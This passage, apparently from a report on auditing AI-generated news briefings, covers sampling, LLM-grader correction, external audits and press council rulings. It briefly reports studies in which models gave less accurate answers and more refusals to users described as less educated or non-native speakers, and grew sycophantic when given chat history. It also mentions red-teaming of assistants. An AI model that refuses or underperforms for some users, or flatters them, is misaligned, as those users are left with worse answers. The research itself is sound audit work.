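### Using software to choose what people check

An automated grader can read every briefing and flag the suspicious ones. People then check a random sample of the flagged briefings and another of the rest. Suppose the grader flags 10,000 of the 200,000 briefings, and people again have time to check 1,500.

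| Group | Briefings | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 4,000 | 3,600 to 4,400 |
| Not flagged | 190,000 | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 950 | 400 to 2,200 |
| Total | 200,000 | 1,500 | | 4,950 | 4,300 to 6,300 |

The interval for the total is narrower than the sum of the two above it, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be far off in the same direction. If the graders had checked 1,500 briefings drawn at random from all 200,000 and found the same error rate, the interval would have run from about 3,600 to 6,800. Flagging therefore made the estimate more precise without taking more human time.

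The unflagged group contains only about a fifth of the estimated errors, but its interval is twice as wide as the flagged group's. Each error the graders find in the unflagged sample stands for 190 briefings, compared with 20 in the flagged sample. If they had found seven errors in the unflagged sample instead of five, the estimate would have been 380 higher.

If the publisher checked only the flagged briefings, where most of the errors are, it would get a precise estimate of 4,000 errors but miss the other 950 and have no evidence that they existed.

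YouTube uses a larger version of this method to estimate how many views go to videos that break its rules. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains that software scores each video for risk, and the company divides views into five groups, four based on score and one for videos without a score. Each day, YouTube samples thousands of views for people to review, and it adjusts each group's sample size based on the previous 90 days' results. In Barnett's worked example, the lowest-risk group has a violation rate of 0.05% but gets about half of the 4,000 daily checks because it contains 80% of all views.

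Pinterest weights each post individually instead. A post's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and how risky the software rates it. To correct for these unequal chances, Pinterest divides each post's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. Across three policy areas, the weighting put between 6 and 11 times as many rule-breaking posts into a sample of the same size.

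All these designs use the flagging software only to choose which outputs people or a separate grader will judge. If the software is bad at flagging, the estimate becomes less precise, but not systematically too high or too low.

To find out which subscribers were affected, the publisher could ask people to read all 10,000 flagged briefings. This would take 500 hours and turn up about 4,000 wrong ones, but it would miss about 950 more among the 190,000 briefings that weren't flagged.

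### Badly served groups and repeated users

An accurate average can hide a group of users for whom the system works badly. Suppose that 5% of subscribers read their briefing in Welsh. The 45 errors in the first audit might include 15 in the 75 Welsh briefings and 30 in the 1,425 English ones. The overall error rate would still be 3.0%, but it would be about 2% in English and 20% in Welsh. Each day, about 2,000 of the 10,000 Welsh readers would get a faulty briefing.

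With only 75 Welsh briefings in the sample, the interval for their error rate is wide, from about 12% to 30%. The auditor can check extra Welsh briefings and give each one less weight in the overall figure. But the auditor has to decide in advance which groups to look at, and the publisher may not know about the most important ones. For example, a fault could affect everyone with a very short reading history.

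Taking many briefings from the same person causes a different problem. If a subscriber's settings confuse the software on Monday, they will probably confuse it on Tuesday too, so her second briefing adds less information than a stranger's would. The effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of briefings from each person and *ρ* measures how strongly errors cluster within people, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all of a person's briefings are wrong or none are). Suppose an auditor collects 1,500 briefings by taking a month's worth from each of 50 subscribers, and *ρ* is 0.2. The sample is then worth only about 220 independent briefings. With 45 errors, the correct interval is roughly 1.4% to 6.2%, much wider than the 2.2% to 4.0% that the auditor would get by ignoring the problem. The simplest way to avoid this is to take one briefing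 per subscriber.

Reused scripts can have the same effect across different people. If all 1,500 briefings contain the same script for the lead story, the graders have checked only one script for that story.

### When graders disagree

Two graders can agree on nearly every briefing and still disagree about most of the errors. Suppose each marks 45 of the 1,500 briefings as wrong, but they have only 15 in common. They agree on 1,440 briefings, or 96%, which sounds excellent. But two people who each picked 45 briefings at random would agree on about 94%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

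$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is about 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. An auditor who found a kappa this low should probably rewrite the definition of an error before reporting what share of outputs are wrong.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a usual way of settling individual cases, in which the company may have two people review a post and a third decide if they disagree. Every case then gets a verdict, but the verdicts may not be consistent over time. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that prevalence only "appeared to increase" because the company had improved its reviewers' training and workflow. If so, the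 earlier figures were too low.

A publisher can guard against this by keeping a set of old briefings with agreed verdicts and having its graders mark them again whenever their training or definitions change. If the old briefings now get worse verdicts, the grading has changed. Pinterest similarly tests its automated grader on examples that its policy experts have labelled.

### Model graders and their blind spots

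A publisher that wants a daily estimate for every group of users may want to have a language model do the grading. Pinterest has done this for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues say that it cut the cost by more than 90%, with accuracy within about 3% of human reviewers'.

A fairly accurate grader can still give a misleading count when errors are rare. Suppose a model catches 90% of the wrong briefings but also flags 2% of the correct ones. If 3% of briefings are really wrong, it will flag 4.64% (0.9 × 3% + 0.02 × 97%), which overstates the problem by more than half. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction developed for imperfect screening tests. In terms of errors, it is

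$$\text{true rate} = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

where *m* is the share of briefings the model flags, *r* is the share of wrong briefings it catches and *f* is the share of correct briefings it flags by mistake. In this case, (4.64 − 2)/(90 − 2) gives 3.0%.

The publisher has to estimate *r* and *f* by having people grade some of the same briefings. If the model wrongly flagged 10 of 500 correct briefings, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected error rate anywhere between 1.2% and 4.0%. Only more human grading can narrow that range, even if the model checks another million briefings. To keep the measure simple, Pinterest's team normally leaves its published trend uncorrected and monitors the model's error rates separately.

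*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the grader's error rates, with intervals, alongside the result. It also warns against assuming that a grader judges two models equally well. If a publisher switches models and the measured error rate falls, the new model may be better, or its errors may be harder for the grader to detect.

Model graders tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent graders would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten graders built from five open-weight models to choose the better of two answers, and compared their choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.21. If we put this correlation into the formula we used for repeated users, with graders in place of briefings, the ten graders are worth about 3.5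 independent ones.

Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single model. The overlap in errors may be smaller when models check a briefing against its source article, which is a different task from choosing between two answers.

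Researchers disagree about whether using another company's model helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. Hossain and colleagues tested newer models and found that the strongest ones from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did with each other. Even a different type of grader may not be independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model.

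The overlap matters most when the grader resembles the model that wrote the text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, explains that a model may give high marks to clinical text with errors that its whole model family misses. The Washington Post's podcast, in which one language model vets another's script, could have the same weakness. Model graders may also be less accurate for the groups that an average already hides. *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well models spot cultural errors, cites earlier research in which models often gave middling scores to text in languages with little training data.

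Asking more models won't reveal a blind spot they all share, so people have to check some of the briefings that the model passed. In the two-group example, they checked a sample of 1,000 and found only five errors. This work is dull and an obvious place to cut costs, but without it nobody would know about the other 950 people.

### The rates that platforms publish

Social media companies have published prevalence figures for years, although these mostly measure rule-breaking rather than factual error. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2026. YouTube's figure, which covers all its rules except those on spam, fell from 0.63–0.72% of views at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

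Each company gives a range, which is more useful than a single number, but the ranges account only for random sampling error, not for changes in what counts as a violation. Google acknowledges in *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* that YouTube's rate rose slightly when it tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, though the videos had not necessarily become any worse.

Meta said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed nudity and sexual activity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views, and in it Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall, if any, came from the new way of measuring.

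The Meta figure closest to an error rate for a briefing service is what the company calls precision, the share of its removals that were correct, because it measures Meta's own mistakes rather than its users' behaviour. Precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was wrong.

All of these companies write the definition, draw the sample and choose the graders. Pinterest keeps its actual rates for sensitive policies confidential and publishes only relative results. Barnett judged YouTube's method to be statistically sound, but Google commissioned and paid for his review. He worked from documents and interviews, without access to the underlying data, and did not assess the quality of the human review. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) provides an estimate from outside the companies. It measures the prevalence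 of misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, using about 3.3 million posts from October 2025.

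## Auditing from outside, without the company's records

A journalist who wants to know how often a chatbot gets the news wrong can't draw a random sample of its answers, because only the company has the records. She can ask it questions herself, run accounts that imitate users, or persuade real users to share what they saw. In the EU, researchers can also ask some companies for their data.

### Asking every assistant the same questions

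The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from what audiences had searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Who is the Pope?" The broadcasters collected the answers in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

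Next, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it wrongly attributed opinions to a broadcaster. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. Each broadcaster's project team checked every significant problem its journalists reported. This should have removed some false alarms but would not have found errors the journalists missed.

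The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. So it would be misleading to report that 45% of the answers were false.

The overall figure also depends heavily on Gemini, which had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the others. Without Gemini, the total would have been about 34%. Gemini's poor result came mostly from missing or faulty sources. On factual accuracy alone, it did best, with significant errors in 14% of its answers, while ChatGPT did worst with 20%.

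These results are for set questions and don't measure how often ordinary users received wrong answers. Each question was asked in a new chat, with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The study also gave every question equal weight. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" If people asked only those two questions, 13% of answers would have a significant problem when nine in ten questions were about the World Cup, and 44% when nine in ten were about the trade war.

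The BBC had run a smaller study a few months earlier, and the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published another round.

Other organisations have since run similar tests. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Repeating the questions daily can reveal that an assistant is right one day and wrong another, which a single test would miss. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable but some presented outdated facts as current. Several models also presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

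NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). A good result for a company's chatbot may therefore not apply to its search summaries.

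### When the model changes after the audit

The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the EBU tested it. By the time the results came out in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-5.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how such changes affect an audit. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the pitch the same. Facchini repeated the test a year later and again five weeks after that, adding newer models and more pitches, and made 248,400 requests over the thirteen months.

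After the first year, only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used. GPT-4.1 had kept its name, but it behaved differently. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders, and a year later the gap was €12,966. An advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. None of the nine effects Facchini measured changed enough to pass the strictest test on its own, but the overall pattern was very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.005).

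The prompts were identical in both years, so they can't have caused the difference. OpenAI might have changed how it ran the model or switched to another one, and Facchini could not tell which from the answers.

Sometimes a substitution is public but easy to miss. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. Google announced the change in a changelog, but the old name still works, so an auditor who hasn't read the changelog could test the wrong model without noticing.

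The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, so new models did not remove it, but its form could change. With DeepSeek's older model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding, and those who got it received €30,435 more than other funded founders. With its successor, the gap in the likelihood of funding grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

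Facchini warns regulators about accepting an audit that has no date, no record of which model answered and no rule for repeating it. The EBU study is dated, but it only partly records which models answered. It names the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini but lists Copilot and Perplexity only as running their default versions. It had no fixed schedule for another round.

Auditors can't rely on companies' announcements to tell them when to repeat a test. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before retiring a model such as GPT-4.1, except for reasons of safety or legal compliance, but it gave three months' notice and no reason. Mistral also gave three months instead of six. Companies may not announce smaller changes to how they run a model. Auditors could sensibly rerun a few questions every week, and the full audit whenever those answers shift or the company announces a new version.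 Facchini measured bias rather than factual errors, but an auditor counting errors also loses access to a retired model.

### Scripted test accounts

Neither the EBU nor Facchini tested how a system responds when it has information about its user. An auditor can test this with scripted accounts that imitate users and save whatever the system shows them.

Suppose an auditor suspects that the briefing service makes more mistakes for subscribers with little reading history. She opens 100 accounts on the same day with the same settings. For a month, a script has 50 of them read ten articles a day and the other 50 read one a week. She then collects a briefing from every account each day for 30 days, which gives her 1,500 from each group. People grade the briefings without knowing which group they came from. If the graders find errors in 90 briefings from the light readers and 45 from the heavy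 readers, reading history is a plausible cause. To rule out chance, she should also check how much the error rate varies between accounts with the same history.

The advantage of scripted accounts is that the auditor controls everything they do. Real subscribers who read little may also be older or use a different phone, and she couldn't easily separate those causes. But she doesn't know how many real subscribers behave like her light readers, so she can't work out how many people received a faulty briefing. The accounts also take a month to prepare, and the company may detect and close them.

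In 2021 The Wall Street Journal used more than 100 automated accounts to study how TikTok chooses videos. The newspaper assigned interests to each account, which the account revealed only through its viewing, for example by lingering on certain videos. Many of the feeds soon narrowed to those subjects. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than bots. That is a fair objection to claims about the average user, although the Journal found that TikTok also steered accounts with mainstream interests towards narrower material. An experiment with artificial accounts can show how a system responds to a given viewing history, even if few people have that history.

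### Does accuracy depend on who is asking?

A quicker test is to tell the model who is supposedly asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara added short user biographies to multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, command of English and country. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to be less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

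Their developers have long since replaced all three models, so these figures may not describe current ones. People also rarely give a chatbot a biography of themselves, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have stored the same facts. The result is a good reason to test newer models the same way.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), by Shomik Jain and colleagues, compared how models responded with and without two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people. The models tended to agree with users too readily when given this history, and the effect was largest when they had a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the person. There is still little evidence that a user's history makes ordinary factual answers less accurate, which is a separate problem from excessive agreement.

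### Data donation

Jain's participants took part in a form of data donation, in which real users give researchers copies of what a system showed them. Users can download their ChatGPT history and share it, or install a browser extension that records answers as they appear. Before grading the answers, researchers should remove names and other private details, including those of people the donor has written about.

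Donated conversations avoid the main weakness of set questions and scripted accounts, because the questions and histories are real. However, the donors are volunteers, who may be more interested in technology than other users and can leave out embarrassing conversations. For *WildChat* (2024), Wenting Zhao and colleagues collected a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT's models in return for permission to record the conversations. These were real requests, but people who seek out a free research chatbot may want different things from those who pay for their own account.

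Donations are also a poor way to find a rare error. If 500 of the briefing service's 200,000 subscribers donated everything they received on the day of the fuel tax mistake, there would be a 37% chance that none of them had received the false statement. A donated briefing also wouldn't normally show which version of the model wrote it or which articles the software read, so researchers might find an error but be unable to explain it.

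Even with the full text, it can be hard to judge whether an answer served the person who asked, because a factually correct answer can still look evasive to them. In *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming a Newsbot*, Silva, Franz and Kroehler (2025) describe a test of an election assistant built by Spotlight PA, a news organisation in Pennsylvania. The publisher cooperated, and the team analysed more than 3,000 queries and answers. They found the tool relatively safe, but said that not knowing what users intended made traditional auditing very difficult.

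### Data that the law can open

The EU's Digital Services Act lets some researchers ask companies for data. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group on 31 August 2026 as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers can't yet use these rules to obtain its data.

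The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear how far the Act covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

Google and Bing are the only other search engines on the list, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Google's AI summaries appear within its search engine, and in April Italy's media regulator asked the Commission to assess them under the Act (Reuters, *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May counted 28 designated platforms and search engines after the August decision. Claude and Perplexity are not among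 them, and the briefing service, with 200,000 subscribers, is far too small to be designated.

Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data that isn't public if they need it to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or media pluralism. They apply to a national regulator, which examines the request and sends it to the company, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains. The company can ask for changes if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security problem. Applicants have to be independent of commercial interests, so a newspaper would probably need to partner with a research organisation.

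The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests, asking Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay to read the AI summary. The data would show whether publishers are losing readers, but not whether the summaries are accurate. It is unclear whether Google has handed it over.

In principle, researchers could use the same procedure to request a random sample of the answers that ChatGPT users actually received, with the model version for each. No other outside method can provide that. OpenAI would probably raise the same privacy objections as it did in New York, and it can't hand over conversations it has already deleted. Article 40(12) of the Act is an easier route because it doesn't require vetting, but it covers only publicly accessible data, and an answer shown to one user isn't public.

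The Commission itself has stronger powers over these companies. It can demand information, inspect their premises and order access to their databases and algorithms.

### The companies' objections

Companies often respond to an outside test by saying that nobody normally uses the product that way. When The New York Times showed that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, OpenAI told the court in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI said the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, using "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

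OpenAI had a point about frequency, because an answer that takes thousands of attempts to produce is weak evidence of what most users see. Results also depend on the testers' skill. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people try to make shopping assistants produce harmful answers. On average, 4.0% of their attacks succeeded when they worked alone and 14.2% when they had help from AI. Neither rate measures how often shoppers receive harmful answers.

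But the failures are real even if the questions are unrepresentative, and that objection applies much less to the EBU's questions, which came from ordinary searches and weren't chosen for their difficulty. A company that considers the questions unrepresentative could publish an error rate from its own records, with the method, or let an independent auditor draw the sample.

Companies also object that auditors break their terms of service. ChatGPT's terms, for instance, forbid users from extracting its output automatically. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who had been collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. Facebook said a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required it to protect users' privacy. An official at the agency called this inaccurate and said the settlement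 allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

Breaking a website's terms is not necessarily a crime. In a 2020 case brought by researchers who wanted to use fictitious accounts to test job websites for discrimination, a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that merely violating the sites' terms would not break the main American anti-hacking law. Still, a company can close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, which may be enough to stop a small research group.

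Auditors can avoid much of this by paying for access through a company's API, which lets other software use its models. Facchini did so under each provider's published terms. But those requests included no memory of earlier conversations and none of the instructions that a company adds in its consumer app. An auditor who follows the rules this way may therefore test something quite different from what the public uses.

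## Judging complaints about an output that has disappeared

An outside audit can estimate how often a system is wrong, but it can't settle an individual complaint. If a subscriber complains that her briefing wrongly said the finance minister will raise fuel tax, somebody has to decide whether the publisher made a mistake and what it should do about it. In many countries, newspapers leave such decisions to a press council, a body outside the newsroom that uses a published code to judge complaints.

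### How a press council reaches a decision

Most of Britain's national newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), whose members agree to follow the Editors' Code of Practice. Clause 1 of the code deals with accuracy. IPSO's *Minutes of the Complaints Committee Meeting* (2025) include the clause and a case about a single wrong word.

In October 2025 The National, a Scottish newspaper, ran a story on page 9 under the headline "Trump's son joins Gaza peace talks". The second paragraph correctly identified the attendee as Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. When a reader complained about the headline, the newspaper replied that the text made clear who had attended.

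Clause 1 requires publishers to take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information. IPSO's committee found that putting the wrong person in a headline was a failure of care, and added that an article should support its headline rather than correct it. Publishers only have to correct significant inaccuracies. The committee considered this one significant because it was in the headline and misled readers about which of Trump's relatives was taking part in global peace talks. Corrections must also be prompt, and The National had not offered one.

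The clause also requires due prominence, which means placing a correction where readers are likely to see it, in proportion to the error. The mistake was on page 9, so the committee wanted the correction there or further forward, or in the newspaper's corrections column. Clause 1 asks for an apology only "where appropriate", and the committee didn't demand one. The case took 88 days from complaint to conclusion.

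For more serious breaches, IPSO can make a publication print an adjudication, which is the council's own reasoned ruling.

### When the publisher can't say what was true

On 25 May 2025 the Telegraph's website published an article about a couple who earned £345,000 a year and said higher private school fees had forced them to cut back on holidays. Ian Fraser, a freelance journalist, doubted that the family existed. According to IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), he pointed out that the family photographs were stock images from 2012 and 2014, and that there was no trace of the couple online. He also found it implausible that they would balk at paying their gardener an extra £15 a year.

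The Telegraph removed the article after seven hours, before it knew of Fraser's complaint. It apologised 24 days after publication, admitting that the photographs showed other people and that it had been unable to verify the details. It denied speculation that AI had created the story. Tobitt confirmed in *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published* that a real journalist had written it after a phone interview arranged by a public relations agent. The man on the phone had apparently given a false name.

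IPSO asked the Telegraph how it had come to publish the article. The newspaper declined to add to what it had already told the regulator, saying that its internal investigation was confidential and that its apology had dealt with the breach.

The committee found a serious failure of care because the Telegraph had provided no evidence that it checked the story adequately before publication, yet had lost confidence in it within hours. The committee welcomed the apology but said it didn't explain what was wrong with most of the article. The Telegraph didn't know which details were true, so it could neither explain the errors nor correct them. IPSO therefore ruled that a correction could not remedy the breach and ordered an adjudication instead. The Telegraph had to publish the adjudication as a separate article, link to it from the top half of its homepage for 24 hours and add a link to the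 earlier apology.

Removing the article quickly helped the Telegraph a little, since the committee took it into account when deciding where the adjudication should appear. But it didn't count as a correction. Someone who had already read the article would not learn from its removal that it was unreliable.

IPSO took the same view of a complaint against Press Gazette, a journalism trade magazine. The magazine had already deleted a misleading claim about what a man had said at a council meeting. IPSO still required a correction, and wanted it directly under the headline because the claim had been in the sub-headline.

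In Germany, Business Insider published a mother's first-person account of working from home with a small child, under the name of an author who was really an AI. It later deleted the text. Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026) reports that the country's press council still found Business Insider in breach of its duty to correct. In the same round of rulings, the council reprimanded Stern's website, which said it had dealt with a faulty article but had only changed its date.

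A generated briefing disappears from view without anyone deleting it. If disappearance were enough, its publisher would never have to correct anything.

Fraser's case also suggests that a missing record can count against the publisher, because IPSO expects publications to show what they did to avoid errors. The case is imperfect evidence of this, since the Telegraph had already accepted that it had not taken due care. But a publisher that had neither the disputed briefing nor any evidence of how it tested the software would have even less to show a committee.

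### What press councils have decided about AI

Press councils have generally held publishers responsible for AI material in the same way as for anything else they publish. Elizabeth Steigenberger, in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, explains IPSO's position that the code applies to all published content, whatever tools the publisher used.

The German council added a similar rule to the preamble of its code in September 2024. It saw no need to make newsrooms label AI-generated text, but they must mark AI images as illustrations (Deutscher Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024)). It had already enforced the image requirement against the magazine Lisa, which had used AI to produce a supplement of 99 pasta recipes. The council objected that readers would take the pictures for photographs of real dishes (Deutscher Presserat's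 *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023)).

South Africa's council went further, requiring that AI-generated material "must be checked by human eyes and hands" (quoted in Ndlovu 2024, *Publications are responsible for AI errors*). The briefing service could not follow this rule because it sends too many briefings for people to check.

One of the most relevant rulings for AI summaries concerned a summary written without AI. In March 2025 the New Zealand Herald republished a story by the broadcaster RNZ about ferry contracts and added its own summary in bullet points. In one of them, the newspaper wrote that the government had cancelled a $3 billion order with the shipbuilder Hyundai because of cost blowouts. But the Hyundai contract had a fixed price of $551 million, and the $3 billion covered the whole project, including port work. When Wayne Smith complained the next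 day, the newspaper referred him to RNZ. It published a correction only in May, after acknowledging that one of its own producers had written the summary.

The New Zealand Media Council upheld the complaint (*Wayne Smith against the New Zealand Herald*, 2025). It held the newspaper responsible for what the paper had added and rejected the argument that the paper couldn't amend syndicated material (NZ Herald, 2025). By the same reasoning, a publisher that generates a summary of an accurate article could not refer complaints about the summary to the article's author or, presumably, to the company that supplied the model.

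### Testing one briefing against Clause 1

All those rulings concerned material that anyone could read. Suppose instead that the briefing service's publisher belongs to IPSO, and one subscriber complains that her briefing said the minister "will raise fuel tax".

IPSO can consider complaints from people directly affected by a breach, in some serious cases from groups that represent them, and from third parties who want to correct a significant inaccuracy in published information. The subscriber is a third party, because the false statement is about the minister. Johnson's *Understanding third-party complaints* explains that IPSO then asks whether it can investigate without the person concerned, and whether doing so would be appropriate. IPSO probably could investigate without the minister here, since the source article shows what the minister said. It is less clear whether a text sent to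 one subscriber is "published information".

The rules would work badly if a briefing revealed something private about a named person, such as an illness. IPSO doesn't take up privacy complaints without that person's consent. This makes sense for a newspaper article, because the person can usually find out about it and decide whether to complain. But when only one subscriber has seen the text, the person it describes may never hear of it, and the subscriber has no standing to complain. A council could fix this by accepting a report from the subscriber and contacting the person described itself.

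The subscriber would also have to show that her briefing said what she claims. A regional court in Munich dealt with this problem in May 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A publishing house said that a search for its name with the German word for "scam", which Google's software had suggested, produced a summary linking it to subscription traps. By the time of the hearing, the same search produced a different text. The publishing house had emails with copies of the earlier summaries attached, and a printout of a full page of results from a later search. The court accepted these as credible evidence that the summaries had appeared (LG München I, 2026).

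The court was deciding on an interim injunction, for which the claimant only has to make its case credible. Screenshots are easy to fake, and few subscribers would think to email one to a colleague. A publisher with an output record could settle the matter by looking up the briefing. If the publisher has chosen not to keep records, it seems fair for the adjudicator to accept a plausible account from the subscriber unless the publisher can give a reason to doubt it. Otherwise the publisher would benefit from not keeping records.

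A publisher would have to keep the records for at least four months, because IPSO normally accepts complaints for that long after publication. If it deleted everything after 90 days, it could face a valid complaint about a briefing it no longer had. It would also need to exempt disputed briefings from deletion, since Fraser's complaint took 262 days.

In the Kushner case, IPSO judged whether the error was significant by what it was about and where it appeared, and did not try to count the readers it had misled. On that approach, a false statement about a tax rise would probably be significant even if only one person read it. The number of readers should still affect how the complaint is handled. IPSO can reject disproportionate complaints, and a ruling with a public notice would be a lot of effort for a slip that reached one subscriber. But neither the subscriber nor the council can tell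 whether she was the only one who saw it, so the publisher should have to search its records before the council decides on a remedy.

The requirement to take care is harder to apply, because nobody at the publisher read the briefing before it went out. A strict reading of the South African guidance would make every such briefing a breach, including the correct ones. But if a publisher only had to show that it tested the system before release, no individual error would be a breach. The Washington Post would have struggled to meet even that weaker standard, because it released its podcast after most of the test scripts had failed.

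A workable standard would probably require evidence about both. The publisher could show the error rate it measured before release, the rate it considered acceptable and why, and the results of its regular samples since then. It could also show that software compared this briefing with the source article before it was sent. After a complaint, a person should read the briefing. The Munich court expected something similar of Google. It said the company could compare a summary with the web pages behind it, using automated controls if necessary, and noted that Google had not done so even after the publishing house complained.

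### One decision for many different readers

The subscriber may be one of 400 people who received different versions of the error, a few of them with an invented quotation.

When IPSO receives large numbers of complaints about the same point of fact, it combines them into one "lead" or "summary" complaint, according to its *Multiple complaints*. If it picks a lead complainant, it explains this to the others and tells them the outcome. If the lead complainant settles with the publisher, IPSO publishes a statement of the settlement and sends it to everyone else who complained. Anyone who is dissatisfied can object, and the committee then considers whether reopening the case would be proportionate. Fraser was the lead complainant for several people who had raised concerns about the Telegraph's article.

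New Zealand's council also considered three people's complaints together. All three were about the same Herald story and the correction the newspaper had printed, and the council found them similar enough to combine, although one also cited nine other stories (NZ Media Council, 2024).

With generated briefings, the adjudicator would first have to decide which complaints are about the same error, since each subscriber may have read a different sentence. The adjudicator could start with the source article, because every false version contradicts the same line in it. The lead complaint should probably be the most serious one. Otherwise, a publisher might settle with someone who read "will raise fuel tax" by explaining what the minister had said, and never admit that its software had also made up a quotation. The right to object would protect a subscriber who had seen the quotation only if she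 had complained.

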